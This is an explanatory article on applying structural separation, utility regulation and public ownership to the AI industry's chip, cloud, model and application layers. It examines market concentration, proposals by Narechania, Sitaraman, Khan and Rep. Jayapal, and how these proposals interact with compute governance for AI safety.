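# Structural separation, utility regulation and public ownership in the AI industry, and what they mean for AI safety

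## The layers of the AI industry and who controls them

Structural separation, utility regulation and public ownership are three old ways of dealing with an industry that a few firms control. Structural separation bars a firm in one layer of an industry from owning or operating a business in another. Utility regulation requires a firm to serve everyone, including rivals, on terms that a public body oversees. Under public ownership, the state supplies the service itself. Governments have used all three on railroads, electricity and telephones. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some legal scholars and advocacy groups, mostly American, have proposed using them on artificial intelligence, an approach they call antimonopoly.

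Their proposals concern a supply chain that people in the industry call the AI stack, because each layer uses the one below. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), divides it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT, the application, for a joke. ChatGPT passes the request to a model, which at the time was GPT-4. The model ran in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia had designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC had made. Those chips depend on two more businesses, memory and the machines that print circuits, where the supply chain is narrowest.

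### From lithography machines to chips

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which are used to make nearly all advanced AI chips. It also has about 83 percent of the overall lithography machine market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A standard EUV machine costs about $180 million. The newest type costs about $380 million, weighs 150 tonnes and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble at the customer's plant. In 2025 ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development and bought from 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*, and it ended the year with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders. A newcomer would need to spend on that scale for years before it sold anything. Canon offers a machine that stamps patterns mechanically and costs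 $15 to $20 million, but no major foundry has committed to using it to make processors in volume.

Chipmakers can work around ASML's monopoly on EUV machines by using older equipment. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, and export restrictions have blocked such sales since 2019. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has still produced 7-nanometer-generation chips on older machines, but that method can take 34 patterning steps where EUV takes nine.

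ASML's customers include the foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44 percent in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies making processors for themselves. Neither figure isolates AI chips. For those, the newest production lines matter most, and TSMC's were fully booked. Such plants cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, so a customer whom TSMC turns away has few alternatives. There may soon be more, since Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the new 2-nanometer generation to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report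 May 2026* (2026).

AI processors also need memory that can supply data fast enough, usually high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies make essentially all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (Counterpoint Research, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter sales of high-bandwidth memory at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, inferring both figures from regional export statistics (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026).

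The same three firms dominate ordinary computer memory (DRAM), with 88 percent of third-quarter revenue. DRAM is scarce. Revenue in that quarter was almost five times that of a year earlier, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Nearly all the growth came from higher prices. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028, and it says customers who used to haggle over price now compete to secure any supply at all.

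Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC. It has about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A top accelerator sells for about $30,000. Nvidia's profit margin has reached 75 percent, about 20 points above its nearest competitor's. Margins that high normally attract rivals, and about 150 young companies are working on more than 200 designs. AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors, more than doubled its data center revenue in a year.

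Software and limited manufacturing capacity hold back Nvidia's rivals. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a programming system that runs on its own chips. Much AI code relies on CUDA, so a buyer who switches chips may have to rewrite and retest that code. Nvidia has also reserved much of TSMC's advanced capacity, which can keep rivals from getting their chips made even if their designs are better.

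### Compute and the clouds that rent it out

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure a single training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the hardware a company or country has by the number of chips. Since chips differ in performance, researchers convert them into "H100 equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 processor as the benchmark. A chip that works twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

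An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. That is a small part of the world's supply. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), published in The Decoder, reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated there were more than 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and that they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. Most chip companies do not disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the totals from revenue and other clues, often with wide uncertainty.

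By this measure, ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself. A 90 percent share for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with a lead based on Google's own chips, so the 90 percent figure probably leaves out most of the chips that companies build for their own use.

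Most organizations that want compute rent it from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and sells access to them over the internet. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26 percent of this market, Microsoft Azure 19 percent, Google Cloud 16 percent, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 percent each, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The top three's combined share of about 61 percent was slightly below the 63 percent of a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025) and about the same as in 2023.

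These figures cover all cloud services, most of which long predate the AI boom, so they only roughly indicate who rents out AI chips. The reasons for the concentration apply to both cloud services overall and AI chip rental. Data centers cost billions before the first customer arrives, suppliers sell chips and memory first to buyers who can sign large orders years ahead, and a customer that has built its systems around one cloud needs a lot of time and engineering work to leave. Even OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

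### Models and applications

Narechania and Sitaraman split the model layer into three parts: the data a model learns from, the model itself, and the means of accessing it. The means of access matters a good deal for safety. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets customers send it requests through a programming interface (API), it can monitor how people use the model and cut customers off. If it instead publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it has no technical means of taking the model back.

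The distinction matters more because models may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause mass harm. Safety researchers worry, for example, that models could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

Market shares for models are less reliable than those for the layers below, because some developers sell subscriptions, others charge by use, and others give their models away, which leaves no common unit of sales. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay from early 2025, lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as the leaders, with foreign developers such as France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek behind or beside them. Sitaraman grants that this layer is more competitive than chips or clouds, but adds that even its newer firms are very well funded. They need that funding because training a leading model is very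 expensive. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, and a business with that cost structure tends toward few suppliers. Narechania has argued in earlier work that machine learning has the traits of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. The number of serious contenders so far is evidence against the strong form of that claim.

The application layer, which consists of the products people use, is the most crowded. A small company can build an application by renting access to another company's model, but it then depends on a supplier that may also be its competitor.

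### Firms in several layers at once

Vertical integration means one firm owns businesses in several layers of the same supply chain. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and has begun to sell them to outsiders. It also runs the third-largest cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Other firms have been expanding from their original layers into others.

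| Firm | Chips | Share of cloud market, Q3 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | 16% | Gemini |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | 26% | Nova |
| Microsoft | Maia | 19% | MAI |
| OpenAI | "Jalapeno", with Broadcom | about 1% | GPT |
| Anthropic | working on its own design | 2% | Claude |

Nvidia has expanded beyond chips. It launched DGX Cloud, a service that rents out computing, in 2023, and it publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI this year, has 3 percent of the cloud market and entered Synergy's top ten together with Anthropic. ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the model developer Mistral in 2025 for a stake of about 11 percent.

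Companies can integrate for innocent reasons. Amazon and Google design chips partly because they are building data centers faster than suppliers can fill them, and they still spend most of their chip budgets on Nvidia's products. The antimonopoly worry is that an integrated firm could disadvantage its rivals, for example if a cloud company favored its own models over those of developers who rent its machines. In the extreme form, which lawyers call foreclosure, the integrated firm shuts out or handicaps rivals that depend on it for an input.

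### Antitrust cases and rules set in advance

An antitrust case starts from something a particular firm has done. A government agency or an injured competitor goes to court, defines the market, and has to prove that the conduct harmed competition. A judge decides on a remedy only after that. The process can take years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, the court ruled against the company in August 2024, and the ruling on remedies came in September 2025. Agencies can act earlier on mergers, because they can block a purchase before it goes through. But merger review does not apply when a firm expands without buying another company, as Google did when it designed its own chips and built its own cloud.

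A rule set in advance applies to every firm of a certain kind, whether or not it has misbehaved. A railroad that must carry all freight at published rates cannot defend itself by showing that a refusal did no harm. Most antimonopoly proposals for AI, including those to separate chips, clouds and models, are rules of this kind. Narechania and Sitaraman think such rules will work better than antitrust cases. They argue that many harms can already be identified, and that waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and politics.

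A rule written for the AI industry as it is now may not fit it later. Narechania and Sitaraman answered in 2024 that products change quickly but the basic organization of the supply chain is fairly stable. Two years later, that holds up well for lithography, fabrication and cloud computing, where the leaders are the same. The borders between layers have been less stable. An AI developer now ranks among the ten largest cloud providers, and cloud companies sell chips. These shifts matter because a rule that keeps firms inside their layers has to define where each layer ends.

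Many AI safety researchers see the industry's concentration in a few companies as useful for compute governance, which means using control over chips and data centers to monitor, steer or stop the development of AI. This approach relies on chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that rules applied there reach nearly everyone. One company makes the EUV machines, one foundry makes most of the advanced chips, and a handful of firms own most of the compute, so a government that wants to know who is training a dangerous model has only a few companies to ask.

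The two programs need not always conflict. Splitting Google's cloud from its models, for instance, would leave the number of large clouds unchanged. But antimonopoly advocates also want easier entry, equal access and new public suppliers, each of which could give more people access to powerful hardware or models. Can governments reduce these companies' market power without losing the means of control that safety researchers hope to base on it?

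## The case for separating chips, clouds and models

Structural separation is the most drastic antimonopoly proposal for AI. It would, for example, bar a company that rents out computing power from also making AI models. Supporters think that a company whose customers are also its competitors always has a reason to treat them badly, and that regulators will rarely catch it doing so.

Lina Khan argued for structural separation at Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), two years before she became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Narechania and Sitaraman applied the argument to AI in 2024.

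### Platforms that compete with their own customers

Khan starts from a conflict of interest. Amazon sells its own goods in the marketplace it runs for other merchants. In 2019 it took roughly half of US online retail spending, and some merchants depended on it for up to 90 percent of their sales. They could hardly leave, and Amazon decided how prominently their products appeared beside its own. Google had similar power over websites that needed to appear in search results, and competition authorities in Europe and India fined it for ranking its own services above rivals'.

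An old legal remedy for this kind of favoritism is to make the firm a common carrier, which must serve all customers at equal rates. Khan thinks this remedy falls short for digital platforms, because they can also watch what their customers do. Amazon can see a merchant's product become a bestseller and then make its own version, so the merchant can lose its business even if it receives equal service. Facebook had technology that showed it which rival apps were succeeding, and it would often offer to buy the company behind one or launch a copy.

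Khan would therefore keep dominant platforms out of markets where they would compete with the businesses that depend on them. Governments have imposed such splits before, on railroads (the Hepburn Act of 1906), banks (the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933) and the Bell telephone system. Khan found that, besides protecting fair competition, they wanted to keep essential services running when a firm's other businesses got into trouble, to limit the political power of large companies, and to stop a dominant firm from using safe profits in one market to buy its way into the next. The last concern applies well to AI because Google and Microsoft can pay for training runs with profits from search advertising and office software, while a startup has to find investors.

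### The same conflicts in AI

Narechania and Sitaraman expect AI companies to repeat the abuses that Khan described. Suppose a small company builds an application on another company's model, and the model's developer then launches a competing application. The developer could charge the small company more than it charges its own product team, give its own application better versions of the model first, or cut the small company off. These are forms of self-preferencing, in which a firm favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. A cloud provider could do the same to the model developers that rent its machines. Amazon already sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service, where its own Nova models compete with them.

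The law professors also expect cloud providers to copy their customers' products. Several companies have complained that Amazon Web Services copied their products and offered its own versions to the same customers. In 2019, for instance, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB. Investors who expect a cloud provider to copy whatever succeeds on its machines may not fund companies that might compete with it. Venture capitalists call the area around a giant company where this happens the "kill zone".

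Lock-in makes self-preferencing and copying more dangerous because customers can't easily leave a provider that mistreats them. Leaving a cloud provider takes engineering work, and customers also face multi-year contracts and "egress fees" for taking their data out. In 2021 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the top fifty public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own computing instead of renting it. Most such companies still rent, according to Narechania and Sitaraman.

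Their last worry is private power. If most people get information through a handful of models, the owners of those models can influence what a country talks about, and their wealth lets them lobby against regulation. Separation would help less here than with self-preferencing. Splitting Google into a cloud company and a model company would leave two very large companies, each with its own lobbyists, and the model company would have as many users as before.

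Narechania and Sitaraman wrote when the AI industry was young, and they rely mostly on what the same firms did in older markets. Their closest AI examples are news reports and industry gossip. In 2023 Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search engines that license its search data if they used the data to build their own AI tools. Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to direct competitors, according to a guide to the chip shortage from the same year. Neither example shows a pattern of cloud companies sabotaging rival model developers. Advocates can reply that such sabotage is hard to see, which is true, but they could say the same however little evidence there was.

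### A worked example of foreclosure

Some invented numbers make the claim about incentives easier to assess. A cloud company earns 20 on each unit of computing power it rents to a rival model developer and 60 on each customer it wins for its own model.

The cloud company now makes its service to the rival a little worse. It might deliver the newest chips a few months late or take longer over repairs. The rival moves some of its work elsewhere, and the cloud company loses 10 rentals, worth 200. But the rival's model is now slower and less reliable, and 4 of its customers, together worth 240, switch to the cloud company's own model, so the company gains 40 overall.

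| | One company owns cloud and model | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rentals | −200 | −200 |
| Customers won by the model | +240 | 0 |
| Result for the cloud's owner | +40 | −200 |

After separation, the 4 customers still bring in 240 for the model's owner, but that company no longer owns the cloud. The cloud's owner would lose rentals and gain nothing by serving a developer badly, so it wants to serve every developer well.

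At these margins, bad service is profitable only if the company wins more than one customer for every three rentals it loses. If the rival could easily move to another cloud, the company might lose 20 rentals instead of 10, and few of the rival's customers would notice the difference. Foreclosure is therefore a danger mainly where cloud customers have few alternatives and high costs of leaving.

Some economists doubt that a firm with market power needs to foreclose its rivals, since it can simply charge them more. If the cloud company could raise its margin to 30 a rental, losing 10 rentals would cost it 300, and giving bad service would no longer be profitable. Narechania and Sitaraman know this theory but think AI could be an exception. A supplier that holds up other companies' products can sometimes earn extra revenue and discourage future rivals.

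### Why a ban is easier to enforce

A government could leave the company whole and forbid it to give rivals worse service, which lawyers call a conduct rule. But the company would still gain 40 by breaking the rule. If regulators had a one-in-ten chance of proving a violation, a fine of 300 would cost the company 30 on average, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed 400 to deter the company, or 4,000 if the chance of proof were one in a hundred.

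Favoritism is likely to be hard to prove. The Federal Communications Commission faced this problem around 1970, when it restricted telephone companies that wanted to enter data processing. As Khan recounts, the commission admitted that it could not monitor favoritism carefully, partly because even the victims might not know about it. Members of Congress similarly said that bank regulators could not realistically detect every subtly biased loan. An AI developer would have the same trouble if its training run stopped because some chips had failed, since it would have no easy way to tell whether the cloud provider was unlucky or deliberately slow.

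A ban on a line of business spares the regulator this investigation because, as Narechania and Sitaraman note, a company breaks the rule simply by being in the prohibited business. Khan admits that such bans also forbid harmless and even useful combinations, but she accepts those errors for the sake of a clear rule.

US antitrust law offers little help to a developer mistreated by its cloud provider. In a 2009 case, internet providers complained that they could not compete with AT&T because it charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because antitrust law did not require AT&T to deal with them at all. A cloud company that charged rival developers high prices for compute and sold its own model cheaply could make the same defense.

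A cloud company that owns no models could still sign a special deal with one developer and overcharge the rest. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore pair separation with a nondiscrimination duty wherever the separated company is dominant.

### Where to cut

The AI stack has three borders where a government could impose a separation.

| Border | Companies it would split |
|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Google (TPU chips, Google Cloud), Amazon (Trainium, AWS), Microsoft (Maia, Azure), Nvidia (its processors, DGX Cloud) |
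| Cloud and models | Google (Gemini), Amazon (Nova), Microsoft (MAI), SpaceX (xAI's models), Nvidia (Nemotron), and OpenAI and Anthropic if their small cloud businesses count |
| Models and applications | OpenAI (GPT models, ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude models and app), Google (Gemini, Search), Microsoft (MAI, Office) |

Separating chips from cloud computing is the split that Narechania and Sitaraman doubt. In principle, they like a market in which several independent chipmakers sell to separate cloud companies. But they concede that chips and cloud may belong together. A chip that performs one narrow task, such as running a finished model, can be very efficient, and a company that also runs the data centers and the models knows best which tasks matter. The companies make this argument themselves, and the two law professors warn that it is hard to tell a sound engineering argument from a self-serving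 one. They suggest that lawmakers hold off on this separation for now and rely on other rules.

Separating chips from clouds could also reduce competition in chips, the layer where it is already weakest. The most serious challenge to Nvidia comes from the cloud companies' own chips, and a rule that made Google choose between its chips and its cloud could remove one of these competitors. However, Google might sell its chip business to a company that would offer the chips to everyone.

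Narechania and Sitaraman put most weight on separating cloud computing from AI models. They want cloud computing to resemble electricity, a standard product that anyone can buy for any purpose. Cloud companies could then grow only by offering better computing, and developers could use their machines without fearing competition from them. If lawmakers decide that chips and cloud should stay together, they can still separate the pair from the layers above.

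In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic looked like cloud customers, and a separation rule would have protected them. Both now have a small share of the cloud market, so the same rule could force them to give up part of their business unless it exempted small providers.

**Models from applications.** Developers that sell both models and applications also have a conflict of interest, as the example of the small application company shows, but separating the two businesses would be harder. ChatGPT is a fairly thin layer of software over OpenAI's models, and its subscribers help pay for training new ones. A developer allowed to sell only model access would lose that income. Another company would hold the user accounts, so the developer would also know less about the people using its models, which could make misuse harder to spot.

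### The advocacy groups' versions

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organization, would go further than Narechania and Sitaraman. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible separations. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, or make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses. They could bar model developers from other AI markets, which would separate models from applications, and bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. They could also ban big technology companies from owning energy companies and data centers. The list doesn't rank these options or provide definitions, so it works better as a statement of ambition than as a design.

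*AI in the Public Interest* (2023), from the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group in Washington and Brussels, proposed separating cloud computing from the largest "gatekeeper" platforms and regulating it as a public utility. This would not necessarily separate clouds from models. If Amazon had to divest AWS, the new company would be free of Amazon's shopping business, but it might keep the Nova models and with them the conflict of interest that worries model developers. The utility rules would then have to address that conflict.

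By 2025 the Open Markets Institute had a narrower version. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), addressed to the Trump administration, recommends making companies sell conflicted businesses such as cloud after enforcers have found monopolistic behavior. Existing antitrust law allows such remedies, so no new statute is needed. But this version gives up the main advantage that Khan and the two law professors claim for separation, which is that no one has to prove misconduct first.

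### Jayapal's charter framework

The most detailed political proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters. On October 1, 2026, she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter like those of national banks, and it would combine structural separation with safety testing before release, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026).

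Under Rep. Jayapal's proposal, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal told an interviewer on December 1 that Amazon Web Services would have to choose between the two and divest one. A chartered company would also have to stay out of social media and search engines, and it could not own a bank, a retailer or a drug company, among other businesses. The framework would also prohibit overlapping boards and cross-equity stakes, which could apply to investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI.

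Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the safety provisions. Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would have to demonstrate its safety in isolated government facilities and win federal approval. Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could order at any time. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Congress would approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would handle smaller companies. All charters would come up for renewal every ten years.

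The separation, the charters and the testing are all parts of a framework, and Jayapal has not introduced a bill to enact them. Bill text exists only for an older and narrower idea. Jayapal's 2021 Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law, and it did not set up AI charters or safety tests.

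In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), a Capitol Forum op-ed, Jayapal argues that market structure and the profit motive drive AI's risks, so the same law should deal with both. The law would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. But that ban does not depend on separation, because the government could test an integrated company's models just as it would an independent developer's, and could order either to shut a model down.

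The charters could also hinder competition. Many AI startups are worth over $1 billion, and each would need political approval that an established rival could lobby against. Narechania and Sitaraman recall that early American legislatures chartered canals, railroads and banks as monopolies.

Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework leaves the term "AI company" undefined and doesn't spell out what the restrictions would mean for companies organized in different ways. For safety, much depends on what counts as infrastructure. If the term covers only renting out compute, Meta could keep training models in its own data centers, since it owns a great deal of compute but is not a major cloud provider. If the term covers any ownership of AI data centers, every developer would have to rent machines from an outside company for its large training runs. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments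 could make cloud providers liable for what their customers do, which would push providers to screen those customers. Under the broad definition, this screening would reach even the largest developers, which can now train models on their own machines without outside checks by a provider.

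## The case for treating compute providers as utilities

Structural separation limits which businesses a cloud company may own. Utility regulation would instead govern how the company treats its customers, and a government could impose it with or without separation.

### What a utility would owe its customers

A common carrier has to serve anyone who pays, with limited exceptions that might include dangerous customers. Under this duty, Nvidia could not refuse to sell chips to a cloud company that designs competing chips. Amazon could not turn away a developer whose model competes with Amazon's own Nova models, and OpenAI could not cut off an application that competes with ChatGPT.

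This duty is hard to apply when supply is short, as it is for AI chips. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 chips and receives orders for 150,000. If it fills two-thirds of every order, a developer that wanted 30,000 chips for a training run gets 20,000, and the run takes 50% longer. Customers will then order more than they need the next year. If the supplier instead serves whoever ordered first, it favors large companies that can commit years ahead. A regulator would have to approve some rationing rule, and its choice would affect who can train large models. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring chip designers and foundries to serve customers equally at least until chips are less scarce, so the duty would apply while rationing is unavoidable.

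Equal treatment also means that a company can't favor its own businesses. If Google's Gemini team got a new generation of TPU in March, Google Cloud's other customers would have to get it at the same time and on the same terms. A developer that sells access to its models would have to give outside application companies the same versions and usage limits it gives its own products.

Railroads and telephone companies also had to file public price lists, called tariffs, and charge every customer the listed prices. The two law professors want cloud providers to post uniform prices too. A regulator would then have to decide whether a developer that reserves 50,000 chips for three years may pay less per hour than a startup that rents eight for a weekend. The large customer is cheaper to serve because the provider runs less risk of idle machines. Public prices can also weaken competition in a market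 with three large sellers. Each would see a rival's price cut immediately and could match it, which makes cutting prices less attractive.

A rule requiring equal prices does little for a rival if the price is too high. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a cloud company $3 to provide, and it charges everyone $5, including its own model team. A rival developer pays the full $5. The in-house team's $5 goes to another part of the same company, so the company can price its model as if compute cost $3 and undersell the rival without breaking the rule. This works best when the company has idle chips, because when its data centers are full, every hour its own team uses costs it a $5 sale. Regulators have sometimes set the rates themselves to prevent this kind of underselling.

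Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave. Telephone companies had to let departing customers keep their numbers, which removed a major reason to stay. Common technical standards for clouds could similarly let a developer train a model with one provider and run it with another. A common programming interface for models could let an application built on an OpenAI model send its requests to a Google model instead. The professors don't apply the idea to chips, but a rule could require Nvidia to let programs written for CUDA, its programming system, run on competitors' processors.

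### How a regulator would set the price

Regulators of electricity companies usually work from costs. They let the company collect enough to cover its expenses and pay its investors a return:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital)

Operating cost includes electricity, staff and repairs. Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the equipment's useful life. Capital is the part of the investment not yet depreciated.

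Suppose a cluster of AI chips costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and the regulator allows a 9 percent return. The first year's allowed revenue depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the chips to last.

| First year, in billions of dollars | Five-year chip life | Three-year chip life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Depreciation | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Return (9% of 10) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
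| Allowed revenue | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The regulator's guess about how soon the chips become obsolete changes the price by about a third, although the company has spent the same amount either way. If the cluster has 200,000 chips and customers rent them 80 percent of the time, an hour on one chip costs $2.78 with the longer life and $3.73 with the shorter one. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because part of the $10 billion would pay for buildings and power equipment that outlast several generations of chips.

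A wrong guess about how long the chips will stay useful would be expensive. If the regulator assumes five years and nobody wants the chips after three, the owner has recovered only $6 billion of its $10 billion. Either investors lose the remaining $4 billion or later customers pay it. If the regulator assumes three years and the chips last five, early customers pay too much and later ones pay little more than the running cost. Electricity regulators have to make the same guess about power plants, but a plant runs for decades and its technology changes slowly.

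The allowed return can also encourage overbuilding. If investors would accept 7 percent, a company that is allowed 9 percent earns an extra $20 million a year on every additional $1 billion it spends. That incentive is a drawback for anyone who hopes to slow the growth of AI compute. Narechania and Sitaraman list rate setting among the available tools, but for clouds they ask only for open access and uniform published prices. Leaving out rate setting seems sensible given how quickly chips age, though a cloud company could still overcharge as long as it charged every customer the same price.

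### Why advocates want legislation

American courts could in theory already impose some of these duties. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist must give rivals reasonable access to a facility they need. The plaintiff has to show that the monopolist controls the facility, that competitors cannot feasibly build their own, and that the monopolist denied them access it could have provided. Narechania and Sitaraman think parts of the AI stack could qualify, since most businesses cannot afford to duplicate a cloud or a foundation model.

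The claim looks weak for cloud providers even without judicial skepticism, because Amazon has about a quarter of the market and a developer it turned away could try Microsoft or Google. Nvidia comes much closer to being a monopolist, with about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators.

Judges are skeptical largely because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*. Federal law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor sued because Verizon had been slow to fill the competitors' orders. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage investment by both the monopolist and its rivals, and that disputes about sharing are too technical and too numerous for antitrust courts to judge well. It neither adopted nor rejected the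 essential-facilities doctrine.

The worry about investment applies to AI, where companies are spending heavily on data centers that they might not build if they had to share them at low prices. But the court's doubts about its own competence strengthen the case for legislation, because a specialized agency could hire engineers and collect data continuously. The court also gave weight to the fines that telephone regulators had already imposed on Verizon. If a law put a regulator in charge of compute, antitrust courts might leave later disputes to that regulator, so the law would need strong remedies of its own.

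Antitrust scholar Erik Hovenkamp wrote in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) that the current test for refusals to deal is "virtually impossible to satisfy". Recent cases mostly support his view. On January 8, 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Apple, which had stopped sharing data from an older heart-rate algorithm with outside app developers (Network Law Review). The court found that the developer who sued did not meet the essential-facilities exception (JD Supra, *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims*).

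In a case closer to AI, a company that sold faster network connections accused a cloud provider of preventing customers on the provider's platform from using its service. The judge dismissed every antitrust count that defined the market as such services on that one platform, according to JD Supra's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company*. A model developer locked into one cloud could face the same problem.

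Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, is more hopeful about the courts in *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026). He points to later appeals rulings, including one from 2020 that rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims of this kind. So a developer could still win, but it would first have to sue a company it depends on for compute, and Narechania and Sitaraman expect many businesses to avoid doing that.

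### Rules in the European Union and Britain

European governments have passed laws instead of waiting for courts, but so far those laws have focused on making it easier to switch cloud providers. The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, gives cloud customers a right to leave on no more than two months' notice and, from January 12, 2027, bans charges for switching. The Act doesn't require cloud companies to accept a customer, and it doesn't limit what they charge for computing.

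The EU has now added a second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. Cloud companies had not been covered because the usual test includes a threshold of 45 million monthly users, and clouds sell mostly to businesses, whose individual users are hard to count. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers anyway, and on December 8, 2026, it decided that they should. Its reasons included the two services' nearly two decades of market leadership and proprietary features that make them hard to leave, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

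Both companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, identifies two duties that clearly fit clouds. Gatekeepers must let users switch between software services offered through their clouds and let customers move their data out continuously and in real time. The DMA also forbids gatekeepers to use business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which addresses the fear that cloud companies copy successful products. But its requirement of fair and nondiscriminatory access, the part of the law closest to common carriage, covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not clouds.

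The Commission is still investigating, in a third inquiry, whether the DMA suits cloud computing. Before the Commission named AWS and Azure gatekeepers, the International Center for Law & Economics objected that the EU already had the Data Act to cover switching between cloud providers, and that it should not designate companies while the DMA's suitability was still in question. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google.

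Britain has relied on voluntary promises from Amazon and Microsoft. The *Cloud services market investigation* by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which ran from October 2023 to July 2025, recommended that the agency consider both companies for "strategic market status", its strictest regime. In March 2026, the CMA decided not to open strategic market status investigations into them for now. The companies had agreed to drop data transfer fees for customers switching clouds, lower them for customers using several clouds, and connect their data centers directly, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026).

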